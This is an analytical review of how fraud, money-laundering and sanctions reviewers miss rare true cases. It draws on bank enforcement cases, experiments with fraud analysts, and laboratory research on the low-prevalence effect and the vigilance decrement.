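If an analyst approves a fraudulent order, the card's real owner disputes the charge, and the retailer returns the money, loses the goods and pays a surcharge. This is called a chargeback. After talking to the analysts, the researchers put the full cost of a miss at three times the value of the order, since thieves may come back and card processors may impose penalties. They put the cost of declining an honest order at 0.8 times its value, which combines a 50% chance of losing the sale (0.5) with a 10% chance of losing future business worth three such orders (0.3). By the same reasoning as for defensive filing,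 declining is cheaper when the probability of fraud exceeds 0.8 / (0.8 + 3), or 21%. An average order in the band has a 15% probability of fraud, so it should go through.

The retailer learns about many of the fraudulent orders it missed through chargebacks, but only after the card's owner notices the charge. Wrongful refusals are harder to count. Some honest customers complain, but others pay with a different card or shop elsewhere, and once the retailer refuses an order, it can't see whether that order would have turned out to be fraud. Few bank investigators get the kind of regular feedback that the analysts said they got in their normal work, which covered their performance and included particular orders they had misjudged.

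Instant payments leave much less time for review. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of Pix, a Brazilian system that handles nearly six billion transfers a month. A transfer settles in seconds, and the sending bank can't reverse it. The bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night, after which it goes through by default. In 2025, the central bank's recovery scheme returned only about 9% of the value of the claims it accepted. In one case the central bank uses for training, the accounts that received the stolen money passed it on within two to four minutes.

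An analyst who takes six minutes per review can decide five payments before a half-hour hold runs out. If eight arrive together, three settle unreviewed. Six minutes is the median review time the researchers assumed in a simulation of the system, because they had no public source for the real figure. When they moved the simulated analysts' shifts to match the hours when alerts arrived, the share of alerts that expired unreviewed fell from 52% to 2% with no extra hours worked. The exact numbers depend on their assumptions, but if payments are released by default at a deadline, any backlog will lead to missed fraud, however alert the reviewers are.

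### Experiments with working fraud analysts

Two experiments measured how well professional analysts judge such orders. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran the first, described in *How can I choose an explainer?*, and Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated it with changes. Both used real orders from the same retailer and the same three analysts. They tested whether analysts do better when they see the model's score, and better still when software also lists the six features that raised or lowered it most. In both, the analysts worked first with the order details alone, then with the score, and finally with three kinds of explanation.

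| Study and information shown | Share of fraud | Orders | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues: details only | 50% | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 50% | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and explanation | 50% | 300 of each kind | 56.5–59.7% | 25.6–31.1% | 10.1–12.7% | 43.0–50.3 |
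| Amarasinghe and colleagues: details only | 15% | 500 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 15% | 500 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and explanation | 15% | 500 of each kind | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 8.0–12.1% | 57.7–67.3 |

The 50% share in the first study was artificial. The 15% in the second was the actual rate in the retailer's review band, so that test set resembles a live queue, though one with a much higher share of correct flags than most banks' money-laundering teams face.

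In the second study, the analysts were right less often than if they had approved every order, which would have been right 85% of the time. But they forfeited less revenue, between 9% and 12% of what was possible. Approving everything would have forfeited about 13%, based on the researchers' figures and assuming that fraudulent and honest orders are worth the same on average.

Seeing the score made the analysts faster in both studies. It lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points in the first and raised it by almost 6 in the second, so neither result is a safe guide to how scores affect accuracy in general. In the second study, the analysts read only slightly faster, and most of the time saved came from asking for help less often. The score cut escalations from 5.9% of orders to 2.2%, and the study counted an extra ten minutes for each order escalated. The drop in escalations therefore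 accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order.

In the second study, explanations slowed the analysts down and did not significantly improve their decisions, but they did make the analysts more confident. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of between 27% and 36% with explanations.

Working only from the order details, the analysts caught 36% of the fraud when half the orders were fraudulent and 49% when 15% were. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers miss more fraud when it is rare. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have brought their everyday expectations to the artificial sample, which fits the fact that they approved about three quarters of the orders when only half were honest. But the comparison is a weak test of rarity because the analysts had more practice the second time and could escalate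 doubtful orders, which the first study did not allow. The difference could also be chance, since there were roughly 100 frauds in one condition and 75 in the other.

The second study contains a more suggestive pattern. The analysts approved 72% of orders in the first condition and 86% in one of the last, where they saw explanations built from irrelevant details such as the seconds in an order's timestamp. Their hit rate fell from 49% to 30%. In signal detection terms, c doubled from about 0.46 to 0.92, while d′ ended close to where it began, at roughly 0.8. This is what one would expect if the analysts gradually became more reluctant to call an order fraudulent. However, the information on the screen also changed between conditions, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of time.

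Neither study provides much evidence about tiredness. One analyst found the second experiment much less stressful than real work because there were fewer orders to review in the time allowed.

### A queue in which most flags are true

At OCBC, a bank in Singapore, most alerts in the queue for finding money mules are correct, unlike those in the queues described so far. Money mules are people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, report that the share of alerts that were correct rose from 61% under the bank's old rules to 89% with a trained model, while alerts grew from 211 to 302 a month. On those figures, the three analysts went from confirming about 129 mules a month to about 269, and false alerts fell from about 82 to 33. These counts are approximate because the paper also describes the analysts as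 reviewing 100 cases a week.

The main difference is that the bank sends its analysts only the 100 or so highest-scoring cases of the 20,000 to 30,000 that the model scores each week, because that is all they can investigate. If 11 of those 100 are innocent, the model is flagging between one in 1,800 and one in 2,700 of the innocent cases. In the worked example at the start, a false-positive rate of one in 1,250 would make half the flags true. Mules also seem to be more common in this pool than criminal payments were in that example, since 89 a week is already 0.3% to 0.4% of the cases scored.

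The model uses more information than a fraud filter that checks a single payment. It scores each customer using up to 180 days of transactions, past police orders and links to other customers whom the bank has reported. It doesn't hold payments, so nobody has to decide within half an hour.

A short review queue can have a high yield and still miss many money mules. In a test on past cases, the model caught about 82% of the mules at the chosen threshold, but that figure covers only cases that someone had reviewed. The number of mules among the thousands of unreviewed cases is unknown.

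The 89% is also based on the analysts' own judgments. They know that the model ranked a customer near the top of its list, and they read a paragraph by a language model on why the customer looks suspicious. When almost nine in ten alerts are confirmed, analysts could easily confirm a false one too, which would raise the reported yield. The bank could check for this by mixing in some low-scoring customers without telling the analysts which they were. The analysts said that the written summaries made their work easier, but the retailer's analysts also felt more confident with explanations that did not improve their decisions.

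Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. But the article applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III, which lists many of them, includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for software that detects financial fraud, so Article 14 does not cover a fraud model through the credit-scoring category.

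### Matching names against a sanctions list

Sanctions screening compares the names of customers, payers and payees with official lists. The software looks for close matches as well as exact ones, because people leave out middle names and a Russian or Arabic name can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet.

One simple method counts the single-letter changes, additions and deletions needed to turn one name into the other, divides by the length of the longer name, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the list contains Dmitry Ovsyannikov and a customer's passport says Dmitrii Ovsiannikov. Turning the first into the second takes three edits: changing the "y" in Dmitry to an "i", adding another "i" after it, and changing the "y" in the surname to an "i". The longer name has 18 letters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/18, or 83%.

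A customer called Dmitry Ovchinnikov has a different surname from the listed man, but his 17-letter name is also three edits from the listed name, so the similarity is 82%. A threshold of 80% flags both men and a threshold of 85% flags neither, so the bank can't catch the listed man under another spelling without also stopping the innocent customer.

Better software can separate them. If it treats "y" and "i" as equivalent, as they often are in names transliterated from Russian, the passport name is one edit away and scores 94%, while Ovchinnikov stays at 82%. This improves sensitivity, whereas moving the threshold only shifts the criterion. But no spelling rule can distinguish two people with the same name, and sanctions lists contain some common names.

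Because listed people are rare, even a low rate of false matches makes almost every flag false. Suppose a bank screens a million names, ten of which belong to listed people, and its filter flags all ten along with 0.5% of the others. Reviewers then get about 5,000 false matches and ten true ones, so about 0.2% of the flags are correct.

To clear a match, a reviewer looks for a detail other than the name, such as a date or place of birth, that distinguishes the customer from the person on the sanctions list. PayPal's procedure, as US authorities described it in the case below, was to open a case, restrict the account and ask the customer for more information. A different birth date on a passport is usually enough to show that the customer is someone else. Because nearly all matches are false, reviewers clear nearly all the customers they check.

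### True matches that reviewers cleared

PayPal's reviewers cleared the same true match six times. The US State Department had sanctioned the customer, Kursad Zafer Cire, in January 2009 for supporting the spread of weapons of mass destruction. PayPal's filter flagged his account five times between July and November of that year, according to *Enforcement Information for March 25, 2015* (2015) from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers US sanctions. A different employee dismissed each alert without asking for more information.

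OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with PayPal explains why reviewers dismissed six alerts on Cire's account. The first reviewer thought the system only required confirmation of the customer's name and address. The next four dismissed their alerts because colleagues had dismissed the earlier ones, which PayPal said made the new alerts look like duplicates. In February 2013, a sixth reviewer followed the procedure and obtained a copy of Cire's passport. The date and place of birth matched those on the sanctions list, but the reviewer cleared him, apparently without understanding why the filter had flagged the account. PayPal blocked the account after a seventh alert in April.

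If each reviewer had judged the account independently and had a 70% chance of recognising a true match, six misses in a row would happen about once in 1,400 cases. The mistakes were connected because each dismissal became a reason for the next. Treating a repeated alert as a duplicate saves time and is nearly always right when nearly all matches are false, but one early mistake can then leave a listed customer undetected for years. OFAC blamed reckless disregard and the reviewers' failure to follow procedure, and did not say that they were tired or had too many alerts.

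A bank can make the same error on payments it has stopped. In 2019, OFAC found that State Street Bank and Trust had stopped, escalated, reviewed and approved 45 pension payments to a person living in Iran, each with an explicit reference to the country. Fraser-Reid explains that the alerts went to compliance staff attached to the business unit rather than to the bank's sanctions specialists. Because the payments were so alike, all 45 approvals may have come from a single misunderstanding.

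The UK's sanctions authority, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), fined Bank of Scotland £160,000 in January 2026 over a customer whose passport spelled his name differently from the UK sanctions list. K&L Gates' *OFSI Fines the Bank of Scotland for Sanctions Breach* (2026) lists the differences: one changed letter and one added letter in the forename, a missing middle name, and one changed letter in the surname. The invented passport above has the same letter changes. OFSI did not name the customer, but Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, identifies him as Dmitry Ovsyannikov, a former governor of Sevastopol.

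OFSI's *Penalty Publication Notice* (2026) faults the sanctions filter for failing to match the spellings. A separate check for politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions) did flag him on February 7, 2023, but the reviewer concluded that both the EU and the UK had taken him off their sanctions lists, when only the EU had. The bank then processed 24 payments in 16 days. Greenberg Traurig's *UK's OFSI Imposes Penalty on Bank of Scotland for Russia Sanctions Violations* reports that OFSI criticised the bank for not explicitly telling these reviewers to pass every possible sanctions connection to the sanctions team. Duane Morris' *United Kingdom* (2026) also lists poor training as a failing.

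In each of these cases the decisive fact was in the passport, in the text of the payment or on a public list, so the reviewer did not have to make a fine judgement about spelling. The reviewers either misunderstood the question or relied on a wrong answer, and clearer alerts or better instructions would probably have helped more than closer attention. However, enforcement cases are a poor sample, because authorities can point to a written procedure that nobody followed much more easily than they can show that a reviewer's attention had drifted.

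### Deadline, feedback and the cost of a miss

Fraud reviewers often work under time pressure that favours releasing payments. Pix payments go through when the hold expires, and the retailer's analysts said that how fast they had to work depended on the time of year, with Black Friday as an example. By contrast, the US sanctions regulator OFAC (2021) advised firms to hold flagged payments until someone has reviewed them. The advice came in its settlement with Payoneer, a payment company that had let its system release flagged payments without review during backlogs. If firms follow that advice, a backlog of sanctions reviews delays customers' payments, whereas a backlog of fraud reviews lets fraudulent payments through.

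Missed fraud usually has a victim with a reason to complain, so a reviewer can learn of the mistake, though it may take time. Pix users, for example, have 80 days to contest a transfer. A sanctioned customer whose payment goes through has no reason to report it. Bank of Scotland found its mistake within weeks through an investigation into a different account, but PayPal took more than three years after the first wrong dismissal. During that time, PayPal's reviewers had only each other's wrong decisions to learn from.

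The costs differ even more. A missed fraud cost the retailer about three times the value of the order. PayPal processed $7,091.77 for Cire and paid $7,658,300 to settle his case and several others together. Judging by OFAC's starting penalties, almost all of the settlement was for his account, so the miss cost PayPal more than a thousand times the money involved. If wrongly refusing a payment costs 0.8 times its value, as at the retailer, a penalty of that size makes refusal cheaper once the probability of a sanctions violation exceeds about one in 1,350.

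In the invented sanctions queue, one match in 500 is true. Without reviewers, a bank facing such penalties would do better to refuse every flagged customer than to accept them all. It employs reviewers mainly to let the 5,000 innocent people through, so almost all of the reviewers' work is clearing matches, and the ten true matches look much like the rest.

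## Laboratory searches for rare targets

A bank seldom finds out how many true cases its reviewers have cleared. Psychologists avoid this problem in the laboratory by deciding beforehand which pictures contain the object to look for (the target). They show volunteers hundreds of pictures and count how many targets the volunteers miss. They can then make targets rarer without changing anything else.

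### The low-prevalence effect

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the best-known of these experiments. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, which roughly imitated luggage on an airport X-ray screen. The researchers varied the prevalence, the share of displays that contained a target. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) gives the experiment's miss rate at 10% prevalence as 16%. Psychologists call this rise in the miss rate as targets become rarer the low-prevalence effect.

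Other researchers have since found the low prevalence effect in many tasks, including ones involving letters, driving hazards, baggage and skin lesions (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). However, Nakashima and colleagues (2013) did not find the effect in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even among novices, and thought this might be because their task was fairly easy.

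Prevalence in some queues is well below 1%. At the community bank that GAO studied, one alert in 780 led to a report. The best data on such low rates come from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches and found that detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, a group that included 30 of the game's 78 illegal items.

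These frequencies are for each kind of illegal item, not for illegal items as a whole. A player who has hardly ever seen a particular weapon may miss it because they lack practice recognising it or because they need more evidence before reporting it, and hit rates alone can't distinguish the two. But banks also face schemes that are rare even among true cases. If 1% of flags are true and 1% of true cases involve a particular scheme, an investigator will see that scheme on average once in 10,000 flags.

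### A stricter criterion and an earlier end

The standard explanation comes from *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010). A person looks at one item and judges how much it resembles the target. If the resemblance passes the criterion, the person answers "yes" and the search ends. If it doesn't, the person either moves on to another item or gives up and answers "no". The quitting threshold is how long people search before they give up.

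When targets are rare, people raise the criterion and lower the quitting threshold, so they are more likely to look at a target and reject it, and more likely to stop before they reach it. As an invented example, suppose a searcher normally gets as far as the target in 97% of the displays that contain one and recognises it 96% of the time. The hit rate is 0.97 × 0.96, or 93%. If rarity lowers the two figures to 85% and 82%, the hit rate drops to 70%. In this way, two moderate changes could together produce the misses that Wolfe and colleagues found.

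Wolfe and Van Wert found that the criterion and the time people took to answer "no" both changed with prevalence, while d′ and the time taken to find a target did not. Eye-tracking supports both parts of the explanation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects as targets become rarer. Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026), in *No stone unturned*, cite earlier experiments in which people looked directly at a rare target and mistook it for something harmless. The explanation may not apply to every kind of search, since *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes the role of early quitting when the display is moving.

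Yes-or-no answers alone can't show which threshold has moved. A stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, but so can quitting early, because someone who examines fewer items has fewer chances to mistake a harmless one for a target. The remedy in a bank would depend on the cause. An investigator who closes an alert after reading a third of the account history needs a rule about how much to read, while one who reads everything and still dismisses a suspicious payment needs a clearer idea of what to report.

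### Pressing "no" out of habit

Some misses may come from habit rather than a failure to look or judge. Someone who has answered "no" fifty times in a row may press the key again just before noticing the target.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had twenty young adults search for tools in displays of 3 to 18 objects. Ten of them had an extra key that reversed their previous answer. People without the key missed 10% of the tools at a prevalence of 50%, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%. Those with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Before corrections, their miss rates had been 8%, 19% and 27%, much like the other group's, so at the lowest prevalence they caught well over half of their own misses. People without the key also slowed down after a miss, even though nobody had told them they had missed a tool, which suggests that they sometimes noticed too.

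Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence doesn't affect errors when people can correct themselves is too strong for a study with ten people per group. The miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%, and a test that small could easily fail to distinguish a real rise from chance. The task was also easy and quick, with responses averaging under three seconds. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct their answers. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, judge that slips of the hand have not worked as a general explanation.

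Such slips probably matter little in money-laundering review. At the European bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied, investigators had to write an explanation before they could clear an alert, which gave them time to change their minds. Slips could matter more for fraud analysts who approve an order in under a minute. A button to reopen the last decision would be a simple precaution.

### Whether it is rational to miss rare targets

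The low-prevalence effect may not be a mistake, since a reviewer may be right to demand more evidence when true cases are rare. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate how much more.

Let b be the base rate of the queue, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Let x be the strength of the evidence in one item, measured from the midpoint between the averages for true and innocent items. If both kinds of evidence follow normal curves with the same spread, evidence of strength x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a true item as from an innocent one. Saying "no" then has the higher expected cost whenever

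bM · e^(d′x) > (1 − b)A

The best criterion is the value of x at which the two sides are equal:

c = ln[(1 − b)A / (bM)] / d′

A reviewer who treats both errors as equally bad tries to be right as often as possible. If this reviewer has a d′ of 2 and half the items are true, the best c is 0 and the hit rate is 84%, as for the balanced reviewer in the first section. If only 4% are true, roughly the ratio of reports to alerts at large US banks, the best c rises to ln(24)/2, or 1.59, and the hit rate falls to 28%.

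In a queue of 1,000 flags with 40 true cases, this reviewer would catch 11 true cases and make about 34 errors: 29 misses and about five innocent transactions wrongly escalated. Clearing the whole queue unread would produce 40 errors. Keeping c at 0 would catch 34 of the 40 true cases but wrongly escalate about 150 innocent transactions. That policy is best only if a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, because innocent transactions outnumber true cases by 24 to 1.

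We can compare this ideal with the results from the people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment who had no correction key. The first three columns show this group's averages, and the rest are calculated from the formulas.

| Prevalence | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c | Best c for accuracy | Misses at the best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 | 0 | 3% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 10% |
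| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 | 1.04 | 20% |

This calculation is rough because it uses group averages, and the last row is based on only about six false alarms, but it partly supports the objection. Sensitivity hardly changed, and c rose by 0.78 from the highest prevalence to the lowest, while maximizing accuracy would have required a rise of 1.04. Participants were too cautious at every prevalence, but they did not become more so when targets were rare.

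However, the experimenters also told people that it was imperative not to miss any "dangerous" items, which should have lowered the criterion. The corrections are even harder to explain as a rational trade-off between misses and false alarms. Someone who avoids misses only by lowering the criterion has to accept more false alarms. The people with the correction key cut their misses at 2% prevalence from 27% to 10% and still ended with a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, so many of the original misses had not prevented false alarms.

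In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately with unequal rewards than with equal ones. When reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

In a bank or a shop, the best criterion (c) depends on what each error costs. With the online retailer's fraud rate and costs, and its analysts' d′ of about 0.85, the best c is 0.48. In the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, the analysts began almost exactly there, at 0.46, but by one of the last conditions their c had doubled and they were missing more fraud than the costs could justify. A high criterion is much harder to justify in sanctions review, where a miss can be far more expensive.

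### The 2026 meta-analysis

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between searches at a prevalence of 40% to 60% and searches at 1% to 30%. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the individual results, so that experiments with different tasks can be compared.

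The criterion's g was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. It is negative because it was calculated as the high-prevalence value minus the low-prevalence value. If the criteria follow normal curves with equal spread, an average person looking for rare targets was more cautious than about 96% of people looking for common ones. Sensitivity did not change reliably, with a g of 0.13 and an interval from −0.11 to 0.37. The criterion's g alone doesn't give the number of extra misses, which also depends on d′ and on how much criteria differ between people.

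The laboratory evidence for the direction of the shift is very strong. Caruso and colleagues calculated that a new study should also find a negative value, between −3.50 and −0.10. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, or between medical images and simulated baggage.

The size of the shift is less certain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results. The researchers think real differences between the experiments are the likelier reason, but either way the average may be too high. They could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 suitable comparisons they found, because the original papers did not report enough data.

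Most of the low-prevalence conditions lay between 2% and 5%. Few lay below 1%, where many compliance queues are, so extending the results to those queues is risky. Within the range covered, the researchers found that the shift grew by about 0.054 for every percentage point of difference in prevalence. At that rate, going from 5% to 0.5% would add only about 0.24 to g. But the best criterion depends on the odds against a target, which rise from 19 to 1 at 5% to 199 to 1 at 0.5%. Someone who followed the odds would raise the criterion further, by about 80% of their shift between 50% and 5%. The logarithmic pattern in the Airport Scanner data also suggests that the miss rate keeps rising as targets become extremely rare.

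Trial-by-trial feedback, in which people learn after each answer whether they were right, increased the criterion shift by 0.97, with a wide interval of 0.08 to 1.86. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate what happens in jobs where people get little or none, which describes money-laundering review well.

### When a rare category grows wider

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In an experiment that Levari and colleagues published in 2018, people saw dots one at a time, ranging in colour from blue to purple, and said whether each was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell gradually from 50% to 6%, people became more willing to call ambiguous dots blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept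 change. A bank reviewer who behaved this way would escalate more of the merely odd payments when real crime was rare.

Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback determined which effect appeared, so they ran the dots task with and without it. In each condition, participants saw 200 dots, half of them blue, and then 400 dots, 10% of them blue, without being told of the change. The 51 people in the analysis became stricter about what they called blue when they got feedback after every answer, and more lenient when they got none. In both conditions d′ stayed about the same. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results.

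Rarity pushes people in different directions depending on whether they track how often they say "blue" or which errors they make. Suppose someone with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion judges 100 dots. If 50 are blue, this person says "blue" about 50 times and makes eight errors of each kind. If only ten are blue, the person says "blue" about 23 times and makes two misses and 14 false alarms. People without feedback notice only that they now say "blue" half as often as before, so they may suspect that they have become too strict and relax. People with feedback see that nearly all their errors are false alarms and become stricter.

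With feedback, people also rejected some of the bluest dots, which should have counted as blue by any reasonable criterion. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this was partly because people rushed, since they answered slightly faster when blue was rare.

The widening seems weaker and less dependable when people have to search a display. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls at prevalences of 80% and 20%. With feedback, they missed more and gave up sooner at the lower prevalence. Without feedback, misses and search times did not change reliably, but false alarms increased. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and experts to pick out cancerous blood cells. According to Caruso and colleagues, both groups became stricter with feedback,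 and neither shifted significantly without it.

Feedback isn't essential to the low-prevalence effect, however. Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still saw misses triple, but they told people before each set of displays how common the targets would be. This fits the idea that feedback works mainly by showing people how rare targets are. People can also learn this from earlier experience. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, people who had just finished the 10% condition with feedback stayed strict when the feedback stopped, and with the shapes they showed no widening.

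Bank investigators seem more likely to adopt a stricter criterion than to widen what they count as suspicious. They rarely learn whether a particular decision was right, which might encourage widening, but they know from colleagues, training and their own records that almost every alert ends in a clearance. In this respect they are probably closer to people who have already been through the low-prevalence condition. Nobody has tested this on bank alerts.

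### Attempts to remove the effect

Telling people about the effect is not enough to prevent it. In *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect*, Celani and Guevara Pinto (2024) mention earlier attempts in which explicit warnings failed. Fleck and Mitroff also warned people not to answer "no" automatically, but those without the correction key still missed 31% of the rarest tools.

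In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the changes, a burst of displays with many targets and feedback, increased the detection of rare targets. It also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe other attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Showing only half of the items at a time made no difference. Filming people made them better searchers overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Having two people search the same display has produced mixed results. Becker and colleagues had more success with planted cases, mainly when these resembled the real targets.

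*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that using an eye tracker to show searchers which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not help. This is surprising if people simply quit too soon. Becker and colleagues add that the feedback did not even make people search more thoroughly. Software that shows an investigator which pages of a file are still unread might fail for the same reason, unless it also prevents the investigator from closing the alert.

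Giving people misleading feedback works better. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota told people searching mammograms that they had missed more cancers than they really had. Caruso and colleagues describe the result as a reversal of the usual effect, with people too ready to say "yes". Lyu and colleagues doubt that this would keep working in a real job, because people stop believing information they know is unreliable.

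#### Picking the most similar item

For a time, the most promising remedy was to change the question people were asked. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that looked most like the target in every display, even if no target was there, instead of asking whether a target was present. They called this method similarity search. In three experiments with about 40 people each, they found a strong low-prevalence effect under normal instructions but could not detect one with similarity search.

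Requiring people to choose an item in every display works, at least in part, because they can't give up and so have a reason to keep looking. But they also choose an item when there is no target. Becker and colleagues point out that airport screeners would then report a suspicious object in every bag.

Asking people a second question about the item they chose did not remove the effect of prevalence in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect* (Gillies and Kosovicheva, 2025). People first clicked on the most T-like shape in a display and then said whether it was a true T. They were less likely to accept a real T when Ts were rare. In a second experiment, people watched road video clips, clicked on the most hazardous place and said whether they would need to respond to it. They located hazards equally well at both prevalences, but they were less likely to say that a hazard called for a response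 when hazards were rare.

Similarity search addressed the quitting threshold but did not change the criterion. A bank could ask investigators to name the most suspicious payment in every file before deciding on the alert. The experiments suggest that this would make them look harder, but rarity would still influence their decision about whether the payment was suspicious enough.

### How a transaction file differs

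Reviewing a file differs from these searches in most ways, but in both the evidence stays in view until the person chooses to move on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes the same of medical screening images. In the older experiments on long watches, the signals were brief.

The evidence in a search display is already on the screen, but an investigator has to open account histories, follow payments and request documents. Dewis and colleagues studied a task closer to the investigator's, in which people used a mouse to rotate virtual cubes and look for a T on one of the hidden faces. Half of one group's displays contained a T, compared with 10% of the other's. Rarity still led to more misses, although the evidence for this was much weaker with eight cubes than with four. But the 10% group turned over as many faces and took just as long. If file review works in the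 same way, investigators may read the whole file and still miss the crime, and a bank could not detect the problem by measuring how long they spend on each alert.

The targets are also different. In a laboratory search, a hammer is unambiguous and the experimenter knows where it is. A suspicious payment may look much like an ordinary one, and two competent investigators may disagree about it even after a full enquiry. Rarity matters more when targets are this hard to distinguish, because the best criterion is inversely proportional to d′. The fraud analysts had a d′ of about 0.85, compared with 3.7 in Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools, so the same odds call for a shift more than four times as large. In a queue where 4% of the flags are true, an analyst with a d′ of 0.85 who tried only to be right as often as possible would catch fewer than one true case in a thousand. With evidence that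 weak, the criterion has to be based on the costs of errors, because maximizing accuracy would mean clearing nearly every flag.

Unlike laboratory displays, the items in a bank's queue have been chosen by software, usually for a stated reason. Knowing the reason could help investigators decide where to look, but it could also lead them to check only whether that reason has an innocent explanation and to overlook other signs in the same file. Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took about 80 minutes and the cube experiments about 45, while an investigator may spend years working with a low base rate. These experiments can't show whether the shift grows or fades over that time.

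Matching faces is closer to compliance work than searching for tools is, because face matchers and compliance reviewers both decide whether two records belong to the same person. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people compared pairs of photographs. Participants missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only 10% were. In a later study by Papesh and colleagues, rarity had this effect only when people received feedback on their answers, which sanctions reviewers almost never get.

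## Long watches for rare signals

Most of the laboratory searches above took little more than an hour and compared rare targets with common ones. Reviewers also work long shifts, and psychologists have separately studied how detection changes during a session, beginning with radar operators in the Second World War.

### Mackworth's clock test

British aircrews over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, although they were well trained and had good reason to pay attention. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

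He built a simplified version of the job. See (2014), in *Vigilance*, describes a blank clock face with a black pointer that moved 0.3 inches around the edge every second. Now and then it jumped 0.6 inches instead, and the volunteer had to press a key. Accounts differ on how often this happened. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, or one step in 150. PsyToolkit, a website with its own version of the test, gives "just over half a percent" for the original, which fits the second figure. On either figure, double jumps were rarer than reportable alerts at large US banks (about 4%) but more common than at GAO's community bank (0.13%).

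*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more gradually after that. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes in later experiments, with at least half of it in the first 15. If reviewers decline in the same way, a bank that compared their third hour with their sixth would find little difference, because their detection would have fallen before the third hour.

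Some people do not get worse at detecting signals during a long watch. *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* (1961), a US Army research plan, cites an experiment in which 20 to 50 percent of one group showed no decline. It also reports that people who detected many visual signals usually did so again up to four weeks later, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.91.

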